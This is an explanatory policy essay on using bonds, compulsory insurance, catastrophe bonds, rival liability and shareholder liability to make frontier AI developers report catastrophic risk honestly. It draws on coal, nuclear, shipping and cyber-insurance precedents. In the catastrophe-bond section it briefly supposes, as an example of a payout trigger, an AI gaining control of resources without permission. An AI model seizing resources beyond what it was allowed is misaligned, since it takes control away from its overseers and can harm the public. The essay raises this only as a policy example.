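In the earlier example of a failed developer, victims claimed $1,000 billion, suppliers claimed $500 billion and the company had $200 billion in cash. The victims received $133 billion. If $100 billion of the cash had been in a damage bond, the victims would have received that first and then shared the other $100 billion with the suppliers, for a total of about $164 billion. The developer loses $200 billion with or without the bond. The victims' extra $31 billion comes out of the suppliers' share, so suppliers would probably demand better terms in advance.

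A bond also keeps the developer from spending money it would need to pay a fine. Suppose a developer has $50 billion today and will spend $45 billion of it on computing power in the two years that a regulator needs to expose a false report. The regulator could then collect only $5 billion. With a $20 billion bond, it could collect at least $20 billion, though the developer would have to spend less on computing power or raise more money. In the honesty condition, q × min(F, A) ≥ G, the bond raises the reachable assets, A, but not above what the company is worth.

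Only outside money raises that ceiling. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion could gain $8 billion from a false report, with a 5% chance of being caught and losing everything. Its expected loss is $5 billion, so lying is profitable. If it sells $100 billion of new shares at a fair price and puts the proceeds in escrow, it has $200 billion to lose, and its expected loss rises to $10 billion. The original owners can still lose only their own $100 billion, so their expected loss stays at $5 billion. But they now own only half the company, so their share of the gain falls to $4 billion, and lying is no longer profitable for them.

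### Cash, guarantees and shares

Cash is the safest kind of bond for the party that would collect it. In a 2001 survey of American environmental bonds, the economist Boyd calls cash accounts and certificates of deposit "particularly iron-clad". But the company cannot use the money for anything else.

A company can instead pay a *surety*, often an insurance company, to guarantee the bond. The surety usually pays only if the company does not, and it can then reclaim the money from the company. A solvent developer that forfeited its bond would therefore pay the whole amount, just as if it had deposited cash. If the developer were bankrupt, the regulator would still get its money, but the surety would bear the loss and the developer's owners would lose nothing extra. Boyd found that sureties mostly charged between 1% and 3% of the guaranteed amount a year, depending mainly on the buyer's risk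 of bankruptcy. A surety that feared the developer would go bankrupt could also demand collateral or refuse to sell the guarantee.

A developer that lied to the regulator probably also lied to the surety that issued its honesty bond, and insurers can normally refuse to pay when a customer has misled them. Boyd notes that American oil-spill law denies guarantors this defence, and that courts generally hold sureties to their bonds despite fraud by the company. The contract for an honesty bond would have to rule out the defence explicitly, since a false statement is the event the bond covers.

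A *letter of credit* is a bank's promise to pay the regulator if the company fails to meet its obligations. The regulator can draw the money almost at once, so the company has to argue for its return instead of waiting for the regulator to sue. Banks usually issue these letters for a year at a time, so a careful regulator insists on the right to draw the money if the bank does not renew and the company finds no replacement.

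Guarantors can also fail. Between 1982 and 1986, 10 to 15 sureties that had guaranteed coal bonds became insolvent, leaving $36 million in bonds without backing. An AI catastrophe that hurt the whole economy could ruin a developer and its surety at the same time.

The developer's own shares are poor security for a damage bond. Suppose a developer pledges shares worth $100 billion. If a catastrophe cuts the share price by 90%, the pledge is worth only $10 billion when the victims need it. Shares suit an honesty bond better. If a regulator exposed a false report before anyone got hurt, the price might fall by 20%, leaving $80 billion. Pledging shares also ties up no cash. But a regulator that held the shares would reduce the value of its own security by announcing an investigation.

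### Size and price

An honesty bond has to be at least G/q, where G is the gain from understating the risk and q is the probability of detection, while a damage bond has to be as large as the harm to compensate every victim.

The yearly cost of a cash bond is the difference between what the developer pays investors for the money and what the money earns in escrow. If investors expect 9% and the escrow account earns 4%, a bond of $100 billion costs $5 billion a year. The table uses that five-point difference throughout.

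| Bond | Amount | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty bond: gain of $0.8bn, one false report in five caught | $4bn | $0.2bn |
| Honesty bond: gain of $2bn, one in five caught | $10bn | $0.5bn |
| Honesty bond: gain of $70bn, one in two caught | $140bn | $7bn |
| Damage bond for a tenth of a $1,000bn catastrophe | $100bn | $5bn |
| Damage bond for all of it | $1,000bn | $50bn |

At Anthropic's October 2026 revenue rate, $5 billion a year would be about 6% of its revenue, and $50 billion would be more than 60%.

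Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, expected the difference in returns to be minimal on average. That seems optimistic for a fast-growing company with better uses for its cash. But a five-point difference may be too pessimistic for a large listed developer, because cash in escrow makes the company less risky and investors should therefore accept a lower return. A startup might be unable to raise the money at all.

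Honest developers bear the cost of a bond as well as dishonest ones. Holding a $10 billion bond for three years costs $1.5 billion, three-quarters of the $2 billion gain it is meant to deter. The threat of a fine would cost an honest developer nothing. A bond is therefore worth its cost only if the developer might otherwise be unable to pay when the regulator fines it. Anthropic, for example, could pay a $10 billion fine without having posted a bond.

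Frequent releases would multiply the cost of posting bonds. A developer that released a new model every six months and posted a separate three-year bond for each would have six bonds outstanding at once. A regulator could let a single bond cover all six reports, but then a developer that had already lied in one would risk nothing more by lying in the other five, so the bond would have to be large enough to outweigh the total gain from lying in all six.

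The size of the bond should also not depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Boyd cites an official study of 100 landfills whose owners had to provide financial security based on their own estimates of future closure costs. Eighty-nine of the estimates were too low, by about $450 million in total. Suppose an AI regulator demanded a $100 billion bond after a report of high risk and a $10 billion bond after a report of low risk. A developer that understated the risk would save $4.5 billion a year, so the bond would increase the gain from lying. American rules for oil tankers avoid this problem by basing the amount on a ship's size, type and cargo. An AI regulator could similarly base it on a developer's revenue or the computing power used for its model.

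### Keeping out firms with few assets

A damage bond resembles a rule that only firms with at least a certain amount of money may operate. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) studies such rules under strict liability.

In one of his examples, an accident does harm of 100, and care costing 2.49 lowers its probability from 15% to 10%. An operator with assets of 50 takes care because doing so saves it 2.5 in expected liability. An operator with assets of 20 doesn't, because it would save only 1. If the law requires assets of 50, the careless operator has to leave the market. Average care improves, although no individual operator becomes more careful. The Texas bond requirement worked partly this way, by driving small oil producers out of business.

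In practice, some firms would raise more capital to meet the requirement, and they would then take more care because they had more to lose. Shavell credits Rohan Pitchford with this point.

But the rule also excludes operators whose activity is worth having. Shavell gives another example in which the harm is again 100, its probability is always 10%, and operators gain either 5 or 15 from the activity. Since the expected harm is 10, only those that gain 15 should operate. To discourage the others, the law has to require assets of 50, so that their expected liability reaches 5. This also shuts out everyone with less than 50 who would have gained 15, and society loses 5 for each of them.

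Shavell proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm an operator could cause. An operator that can pay for almost all the harm already has nearly the right incentives, so excluding it would do little for safety and might sacrifice a valuable activity. If firms can raise capital, the best requirement is higher, but it stays below the harm as long as raising capital costs something. A regulator that followed this reasoning would not demand $1 trillion from every AI developer, even if a catastrophe could do that much damage.

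### Bonds for harm without precedent

Engineers can estimate the cost of the work that coal bonds cover. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposed bonds for activities whose damage nobody can predict. Costanza and Cornwell explain that a company would pay for known damage as it occurred and also post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the worst possible damage. It would get part of the bond back whenever it could show that the worst case had not happened or would be milder than expected. A court-like body would settle disputes, and the company would bear the burden of proof.

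A bond that is released on evidence of safety gives the company a reason to investigate, which a fine for false reports does not. Research matters especially for new technologies. Perrings points out in *Environmental Bonds and the Incentive to Research* that unprecedented activities have no record from which to calculate probabilities, so experiments done in advance are the only source of information. But a company that pays for those experiments also has a reason to publish only the reassuring results, so someone independent would have to run or check them.

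Worst-case bonds are harder to apply to AI than to a chemical plant, because AI has no agreed worst case. Boyd recommends covering the "maximum realistic" cost. If that meant a disaster as expensive as COVID-19 was for the United States, the bond would be $16 trillion, which no developer could post. A regulator would have to choose a smaller bond that covered only part of the potential damage.

### When coal companies guaranteed themselves

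Regulators have often set mine bonds too low. In Pennsylvania in the mid-1980s, restoring an acre of mined land cost an average of $6,200, while the average bond was $730. A company that abandoned its mine and forfeited the bond saved about $5,470 an acre. Later results were better but mixed. GAO counted more than 450 forfeited coal bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the required work in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. Regulators did not yet know the result in the rest.

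Some states also let a coal company *self-bond*, that is, promise to pay for the restoration without setting anything aside. To qualify, a company needed a record of solvency and had to pass a financial test, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. The total it promised could not exceed a quarter of its tangible net worth in the United States. These rules were meant to limit self-bonding to companies sure to be able to pay.

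Then demand for coal fell. Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources all went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016, with $2.3 billion in self-bonds between them, according to the campaign group WORC's *Now is the time to end self bonding*. HeraldNet's *Coal bankruptcies may leave taxpayers paying for clean up* explains that a bankruptcy judge can decide which creditors get paid and how much. A state with only a company's promise to pay therefore has to compete with the other creditors. GAO later recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding. It found that regulators struggled to judge companies' finances and to get replacement bonds from companies that no longer qualified.

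A spokesman for the National Mining Association disagreed, telling Courthouse News that GAO had not cited a single self-bonded company that defaulted and failed to restore its land. Bankrupt companies can keep operating and meet their obligations, so taxpayers did not necessarily pay $2.3 billion. But the bankruptcies show that self-bonds gave the states no security when the companies failed, which is when the states needed it.

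Large AI developers would probably ask for the same privilege, and their present wealth would make the request seem reasonable. Under the coal rule, a developer with a tangible net worth of $200 billion could promise up to $50 billion without depositing any money. After a catastrophe, that promise would be another claim against a company that might have no assets left.

### Proving a report false before a catastrophe

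Most of the AI bonds that researchers have proposed so far are modelled on catastrophe bonds, in which outside investors take on some of the risk in return for interest. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) both describe investments of this kind. A posted bond would instead be a deposit that an AI developer forfeits for a false risk report, and there appears to be no detailed published proposal for one.

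The hardest part of designing a bond is setting the condition for forfeiting it. A coal inspector can count plants to check whether a company has met West Virginia's requirement of at least 500 woody plants per acre on land returned to forest, but nobody can inspect a 1% chance of catastrophe that way. The absence of a catastrophe also reveals very little. The chance that none occurs during the bond's three years is 97% if the true risk is 1% a year, and 99.97% if it is 0.01% a year. A regulator that returned the bond after three years without a catastrophe would therefore nearly always return it to honest and dishonest developers alike.

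Waiting for a catastrophe would fail with a bond as it does with a fine, because strict liability would leave the owners with nothing whether or not the developer had lied. If the regulator returned an honest developer's bond, the victims would claim it. The bond could then deter lying only if the law let the owners keep the returned money while victims went unpaid, and few legislators would vote for that.

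A workable condition for forfeiting the bond must therefore be something outsiders can check while the developer is still solvent. A developer might forfeit its bond if its records showed that it had left out a dangerous test result, or if it had claimed to run a test it never ran. It might also forfeit the bond if independent testers, using a method agreed in advance, found that the model had an ability the report had ruled out. These conditions would catch many lies about evidence, but they would not catch a developer that disclosed every result and then drew an absurdly optimistic conclusion.

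Courts would insist on clear conditions for withholding a bond. Boyd describes a case in which Pennsylvania refused to return a coal company's bond because polluted water was flowing near its mine. The state lost because it had not shown that the water came from the mine. Costanza and Cornwell's rule would put the burden of proof on the company, but an AI developer that had to prove its model safe might never get its money back.

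The law would also have to set how much of the bond a developer would lose for a minor error. Many American mine bonds are *penal*, meaning the company can forfeit the full amount even if the damage costs less to repair. An honesty bond sized at G/q deters a profitable lie only if the developer would lose all of it. But a judge may hesitate to take $10 billion over one missing table, so the rules would need smaller penalties for omissions that did not change the report's conclusion.

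### Regulators who take too much or too little

Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy (1991), in *Limits to Environmental Bonds*, compared environmental bonds with bonds that an employer might demand from workers to stop them shirking. They identified moral hazard, shortages of cash and legal restrictions as obstacles. Moral hazard can affect the party holding the bond as well as the party posting it. An employer that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers, and a regulator short of money could be tempted in the same way.

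Boyd considers confiscation unlikely when the conditions are clear and the courts are independent. Paying forfeited bonds into the general treasury instead of the regulator's own budget would give the regulator even less reason to confiscate bonds.

The coal bankruptcies suggest that leniency is the more serious danger. Public News Service (2016) reported that state regulators agreed to cut Arch Coal's clean-up bill of almost $500 million to $75 million. Wyoming reduced Alpha's bill of more than $400 million to $61 million. Officials knew that demanding expensive bonds might leave the companies unable to keep operating after bankruptcy.

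Federal regulators faced a similar choice when Safety-Kleen, which ran about 30% of American waste-management facilities, lost an important surety in 2000. The company missed three deadlines to replace its bonds. The Environmental Protection Agency could have closed its sites, but closing them would have cut off the income Safety-Kleen needed to clean them up.

An AI regulator would face even greater pressure if a developer supplied the armed forces or employed thousands of people. Cash already held by an independent trustee is easier to take than money the company has yet to raise, because losing it does not immediately stop the company from paying its staff. A government that feared losing a technological race might still prefer not to investigate whether the report was false.

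### Small rivals and foreign ones

Bonds favour rich companies. A $10 billion bond would tie up about 5% of Anthropic's cash but would exceed the $6 billion valuation of the small laboratory in the earlier example. That laboratory stood to gain $3 billion from understating its risk. Even if the regulator caught half of all false reports, it would take a $6 billion bond to deter the laboratory, and its investors would have to put in as much new money as the company was worth.

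Costanza and Cornwell accept this effect and even welcome it, because they think a business that can't bear the cost of its risks should not pass that cost to the public. They suggest that small businesses could form associations to post bonds together or switch to safer activities. The argument is strongest for a laboratory building a model as dangerous as those of the leading developers. Demanding the same bond from a company whose model could do little harm would be a mistake, so the capability threshold for requiring a bond would matter as much as the size of the bond.

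Sureties could not easily close the gap. All the surety bonds on American coal mines in 2017 came to $7.8 billion, less than the single $10 billion honesty bond. Large construction projects have had the same problem at a smaller scale. ENR's *Bonds on Big Projects Often Fall Short of Full Contract Value* reports that bond requirements had grown large enough to price out potential bidders. Some states responded by requiring bonds for only a quarter or a third of a project's cost.

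Developers might also threaten to leave. Boyd cites mine owners who moved land from federal to private ownership because state bond requirements were lower. Developers might similarly try to avoid a bond required only of companies that train models in California by training elsewhere. They would find it harder to escape a bond required of every company that sells access to American customers, because moving their headquarters abroad would not remove the obligation.

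The record in shipping is somewhat encouraging. The insurance market survived and trade continued when the United States made shipowners prove that they could pay for oil spills, although critics had predicted that the market would collapse and even that maritime trade would stop entirely. In 1996, two years after the rules took effect, shipowners were paying about $70 million a year for the required cover, compared with a worst-case forecast of $450 million. But each ship needed cover for only a limited sum, and insurers had decades of experience with spills. A $10 billion bond for an AI developer would be a much heavier burden.

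A foreign developer could still avoid the requirement by publishing its model for anyone to download and selling nothing in the United States. The regulator would then have to demand the bond from the American companies that host the model for paying customers.

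## Compulsory insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared industry liability

A developer that posts its own cash as a bond can still lose only its own money. Victims could collect more if an insurer, outside investors or rival developers had to pay as well. The developer's owners would still lose no more than their company is worth. But anyone else who might have to pay for an accident would have a reason to find out how likely one is and to charge the developer for that risk in advance.

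### Why developers would not insure against a catastrophe

Shavell extended his 1986 model to liability insurance with a premium equal to the average payout. According to his Proposition 2, a firm that cares only about average outcomes buys no insurance if the harm it might cause exceeds its assets. The developer in the earlier example, with $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, expects to lose only $1 billion without insurance. Full cover would cost it $10 billion, of which $9 billion would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear.

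A small policy is a bad deal too. In Shavell's 2005 example, someone with $10,000 has a 10% chance of owing $50,000. A $1,000 policy would cost $100, and the buyer would still have a 10% chance of losing the other $9,900. The expected cost is $1,090, compared with $1,000 without insurance.

Under strict liability, a risk-averse firm buys full insurance once its assets pass a certain level, if insurers can see how careful it is. Under a negligence rule, it buys none if courts never misjudge care, because it can avoid liability by being careful enough.

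AI developers already seek insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. This fits Shavell's result, since a company benefits from insuring against claims it would otherwise pay itself. Cover for a catastrophe would mostly benefit people outside the company, so a government that wanted developers to have it would need to require it.

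### What the insurer has to see

Under Shavell's Proposition 3, compulsory full insurance leads firms to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it. In the earlier example, a $5 billion precaution cut the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and a developer with $100 billion skipped it. With full insurance, the precaution would lower the fair premium from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the developer would take it.

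If the insurer cannot observe care, the premium is the same for careful and careless developers, and a fully insured developer has no financial reason to spend on safety. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a compulsory $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The insurer may not be able to tell how well the utility trains its operators, so the utility may train them badly. Without the policy, the risk of losing its $200 million would give it some reason to train them well. Paying the premium also leaves a firm with less to lose, which slightly weakens its incentive to take care.

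Whether insurance encourages honest reporting depends on the same condition. A developer that falsely told its insurer it had taken the $5 billion precaution would get the same $10 billion off its premium without spending the $5 billion. With only $2 billion of cover, the lie would save it $20 million. Cover large enough to make a developer careful also gives it a large reason to deceive the insurer.

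Insurers can normally refuse to pay a customer who misled them. If a developer with a $20 billion policy faces a $20 billion claim, it would lose $20 billion if the insurer refused to pay, so it has a good reason to be candid. If the claim is $1 trillion, the owners lose their whole stake in the company whether or not the insurer pays, and refusing to pay hurts only the victims. A law could require the insurer to pay victims first and then reclaim the money from the developer. Because the insurer could recover little from a bankrupt company, it would have to check the developer's statements before selling the policy.

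Cancelling the policy before any accident would be a stronger threat, provided the law barred uninsured developers from operating. The developer would then have to stop selling its model until it found another insurer.

Insurance should not pay a developer's fines for false reports, because the fines would then not deter false reporting. Shavell notes that insurance contracts may be void if they protect conduct that violates public policy, but a law requiring insurance could exclude such fines explicitly.

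### The nuclear industry's shared cover

The United States has for decades required nuclear operators to share the cost of accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors without a limit on their liability. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, all operators owe an equal share of the excess for each large reactor they run, up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

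| Source of money | Maximum per site or reactor | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site of the accident | $500m | $0.5bn |
| Payments from all 95 reactors in the pool | $158m | $15bn |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | $7.9m | $0.75bn |

The total is just over $16 billion. If claims might exceed that amount, Congress has to decide whether to provide more, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

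The pool raises far more than one operator's insurance would, but it does little to penalize the operator at fault. A company with one reactor would owe at most $166 million after causing a $16 billion accident, the same as a company whose one reactor had no accident. It would probably also lose its plant, and that prospect might deter it more.

Insurers' inspections may improve nuclear safety more than these payments do. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) describes how nuclear insurers regularly send specialist engineers to visit plants and recommend improvements. Serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But government inspectors and the industry's own safety body were also active in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

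The payments would have to be much larger for AI. Anthropic takes in $158 million in about 17 hours at its October 2026 revenue rate. With five developers in the pool instead of 95 reactors, each would have to pay $3 billion to raise $15 billion.

### Trout's plan for AI

In 2024 Trout proposed a similar system for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law would cap their total liability and require them to insure against it. Trout was an independent researcher then. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit from mandatory insurance but did not fund his research.

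Trout would set the cap well above what a developer could pay alone and use insurance to cover the difference. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would lead developers to take more care, and thinks they would reduce their activity instead. Whether he is right depends on which precautions remain. Under a $200 billion cap, cutting the risk from 2% to 1% is worth $2 billion to the developer and its insurer together, so they would still reject a $5 billion precaution that achieved this. If AI safety has many measures that expensive, a higher cap would lead to more care.

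By December 2025, Trout had listed more detailed conditions under which insurance reduces harm. Insurers work harder to prevent losses when they cover a few large companies than when they cover many small customers. They also need clear liability rules, preferably strict ones, so that preventing harm pays better than hiring lawyers to avoid blame. And they must have enough at stake that they cannot just wait for accidents and then adjust their prices.

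He therefore recommends requiring only the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion each in insurance against specified catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, as ordinary policies often do. A developer also could not use a *captive*, an insurer that it owns and that covers only the developer itself. A captive would add no outside money, and the developer would be reporting its risks to its own subsidiary.

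Private insurers might not offer that much. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. If that didn't work, he would force insurance companies to offer the cover jointly.

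A $2 billion policy raises the money available to victims by 1% if the developer has $200 billion. It would triple that amount for a small laboratory with $1 billion, but an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the coverage would cost the laboratory $120 million to $200 million.

Trout cares more about creating an expert institution with its own money at risk. But the size of the policy also limits how closely the insurer will inspect the developer. If the yearly chance of a payout is 1%, a $2 billion policy costs the insurer an average of $20 million a year. Inspections that halved the risk would save it $10 million a year. An insurer worried about its own survival might spend more than that on inspections, but probably not enough to check everything a leading developer does.

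A single insurer for the whole industry could keep the benefits of its safety research, which competing insurers would otherwise share. But Trout warns that under a negligence rule it might prefer low industry standards, because courts often judge a company by what its peers do. It would then help less safe developers catch up but have little reason to make the safest ones safer. It might also prefer that no developer publish evidence that the usual precautions are inadequate.

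### The disappointment of cyber insurance

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help the cyber insurance market grow. Many hoped that insurers would learn which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers largely failed to do this, and that AI insurance will fail for similar reasons.

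Cyber insurers had little data because companies hid most attacks. Attackers also kept changing their methods, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires instead of testing customers' defences. A company could truthfully answer that it required a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so better security earned customers little or no discount.

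The most worrying finding for risk reports is that the lawyers insurers supply after an attack sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, since victims could use the record in court (Schwarcz and Wolff, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025). An insurer wants the truth before it sells a policy, but afterwards it may have as much reason as its customer to keep damaging facts out of writing.

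Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic protections to require. He adds that AI models are easier to test than reactors, because an insurer can cheaply attack a working model to see how it fails. Even a premium based only on size would discourage a developer from expanding too fast.

He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the huge WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, insurers paid out only about a third of the premiums they collected. This shows that they charged enough to cover claims, but it doesn't show that they made their customers safer. Their policies also excluded many of the worst attacks.

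Nuclear insurance supports Trout's argument better. In the 1970s, insurers had money at risk but very little data. They put the chance of a serious incident at roughly one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be about right. The latest government report at the time had put it at one in 20,000. But reactors changed slowly and an insurer's engineer could inspect one in person, whereas an insurer would have to assess a new AI model every few months.

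Insurers are mostly retreating from covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

Both sides want governments to make developers disclose more. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer mandatory reporting and testing to new liability, while Trout thinks reporting rules would make insurance work better by making incidents harder to hide. Insurance also depends on liability law, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California policy group, because a developer that owes nothing for the harm it causes has no liability to insure. A law requiring insurance could help with risk reports if it also made insurers send their inspection findings to the regulator.

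### Catastrophe bonds

Insurance companies already pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling *catastrophe bonds*. Daniel Reti, who runs a company that measures AI risk, and the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a version for AI in January 2026, in AI Frontiers. The bonds would work as follows:

1. Investors buy the bonds, and a separate company set up for the purpose holds their cash in safe assets.
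2. The AI developer pays the investors a yearly return, much like an insurance premium.
3. If a catastrophe meets the conditions in the contract, some or all of the cash goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.
4. If none happens before the bonds expire, the investors get their money back.

A catastrophe bond pays out when a condition called its *trigger* is met. A trigger based on damages awarded in court would be accurate but slow. One based on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster but harder to define. The bond could also pay out when total AI-related losses across the industry pass a set amount. That would avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but it would give each developer less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow when a measurable event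 occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

Reti and Weil expect catastrophe bond investors to demand a yearly return of 10% to 14% of the money they put at risk, assuming an average loss of 2% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at its October 2026 rate, would pay for more than that, about $6 billion to $8 billion, if enough investors were willing. But at the same returns, covering a $1 trillion catastrophe would cost $100 billion to $140 billion a year, more than all of Anthropic's revenue.

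To encourage safety, the scheme would tie each developer's payments partly to a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a score independent assessors would give its safety practices. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and let outsiders audit them. However, the payments would be $10 million a year, and even doubling them would cost a developer far less than delaying a release. A developer with bad news would also have a reason to hide it from the assessors.

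The bonds might help regulators more through their price. If a developer reports a 0.1% yearly risk but investors demand a 12% return, a regulator has a reason to question the developer's estimate. The price would be a rough guide to the risk at best. A 12% return could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want a large reward for uncertainty, or that they expect to lose 4% and want a smaller one. Investors might also know only what the developer had told them.

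If the developer had lied, the contract should still release the money to victims. Investors could probably sue the developer for fraud, but after a catastrophe it would have nothing left to collect. If the lie came out earlier, the bonds would lose value, giving investors a reason to sue while the developer could still pay. They would not have to wait for an attorney general to act.

### Making rivals pay

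Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, its rivals would owe the remainder. The proposal is based on the state funds that pay customers' claims when an insurance company fails. Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $1,000 billion of harm, leaving $900 billion for four rivals:

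| Company | Share of the unpaid damages | Owes | Can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at fault | | $1,000bn | $100bn |
| First conglomerate | 30% | $270bn | $270bn |
| Second conglomerate | 30% | $270bn | $270bn |
| Listed AI developer | 30% | $270bn | $200bn |
| Small laboratory | 10% | $90bn | $1bn |
| Total paid | | | $841bn |

This is far more than any plausible insurance policy would pay. But the catastrophe might also destroy much of the rivals' value. If it halved what every company could pay, victims would receive about $420 billion. The small laboratory would go bankrupt in either case, however careful it had been.

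The developer at fault still loses only its own $100 billion, so Friedman's plan gives it no new reason to take care. He would normally make that developer use up its own money before rivals paid anything. He allows exceptions, such as saving a developer that is close to a major safety breakthrough, which might be done by lending it the money. A rescue like this would reduce what the owners stood to lose.

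The plan would neither reward nor punish a developer for being candid about its risk, since the suggested measures do not include the developer's own risk estimate. However, these measures mostly reflect size, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Rivals would owe the victims money even if the developer at fault had lied about its risk.

### Whether rivals would expose a false report

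Friedman expects developers to watch one another, because each could have to pay for the others' accidents. In the example, if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1%, each conglomerate expects to pay $2.7 billion a year for it. If exposing a rival's false report led to safeguards that halved the risk, a conglomerate would save $1.35 billion a year. It might also win customers while the rival delayed a release. The small laboratory would save only $5 million a year, because it could never pay its full share.

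Rivals have some ability to detect a lie, because they can test one another's released models and their engineers understand the results. But they cannot easily see a competitor's internal tests or unreleased models.

A rival that understates its own risk may keep quiet about another developer's. Suppose a conglomerate gains $5 billion by understating its risk. Exposing the first developer would save it $1.35 billion, but the first developer might expose it in return, putting the $5 billion at risk. With only a handful of developers in the industry, each could easily learn that silence is safer. An honest developer would have less to fear from retaliation, so the plan works best when at least one capable rival reports truthfully.

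Even honest rivals might address safety concerns privately. Friedman imagines developers agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and he would exempt such agreements from competition law if necessary. These agreements could make AI safer without making public risk reports more accurate. After a catastrophe, the rivals would also have a financial reason to help the developer at fault deny liability, because they would have $900 billion at stake.

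The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies will act against another company in their industry. After Three Mile Island, operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But most of these utilities did not compete for the same customers, and they had just seen that one company's accident could harm them all. AI developers compete directly and would be more reluctant to open their records to one another.

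A law could weaken the incentive to stay silent by excusing a developer from its share of the damages if it had already given the regulator evidence that a rival's report was false. The regulator would have to confirm the evidence before excusing the developer, or developers would accuse one another just to avoid paying.

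## Liability for investors, parent companies and compute providers

An insurer or a rival can add to victims' compensation, but the developer's owners still lose no more than their company. *Extended liability* makes the people and companies that own, finance or supply a developer pay what the developer cannot. Shareholders then have more to lose from a catastrophe if they are the ones liable, while a liable lender or supplier has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is.

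### Making shareholders pay the rest

Hansmann and Kraakman's *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) proposed ending limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as negligence that entitle the injured person to damages. Shareholders would pay whatever the company could not, each in proportion to their shares. Suppose a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay for. An investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. Under the rule for business partnerships, by contrast, victims could demand the whole $200 million from that investor if the other owners had no money.

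Limited liability would still apply to loans and other contracts. A bank can study a company's finances and charge more if they look weak, but a stranger can't do that before the company harms them.

Suppose Anthropic, with $200 billion in cash and a market value of $1.7 trillion, caused $1 trillion of harm. Its shareholders would owe the $800 billion it couldn't pay, or 47 cents for every dollar their shares had been worth. Someone with $5,000 of shares would lose them and owe another $2,350. Because the company and its shareholders would together pay for all the harm, they would want the $5 billion precaution from the earlier example, which would save them $10 billion.

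Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. An investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in that company would then lose $25,000. But if Anthropic caused an AI disaster that cost as much as COVID-19 did in the United States, its shareholders would owe more than nine times what their shares had been worth, and the disaster would probably have ruined their other investments too. Many would go bankrupt, so unlimited liability would increase the amount victims could collect, but that amount would still be limited.

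It would also make capital more expensive. If the yearly chance of the $1,000 billion catastrophe were 1%, Anthropic's shareholders would expect to owe $8 billion a year on average, and would want about half a percentage point more in annual returns. A small laboratory valued at $6 billion could not raise money if its model were equally dangerous, because its shareholders would expect to owe about $10 billion a year. Hansmann and Kraakman would accept that result, because they argue that a firm may not be worth having if it survives only by leaving its victims to bear its costs.

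Shares change hands, so the law would have to specify which owners pay. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable those who owned shares when victims filed claims or when managers first knew claims were very likely, whichever came first. After a sudden AI catastrophe, courts could usually identify that date, but anyone who had sold the week before would owe nothing. A risk report that kept the share price up by understating the danger would still benefit shareholders who planned to sell soon.

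Hansmann and Kraakman expect that if shareholders were liable for the harm a company causes, those who planned to keep their shares would demand far more information about its risks, and managers and outside analysts would supply it. That could push developers to publish evidence that outsiders can check.

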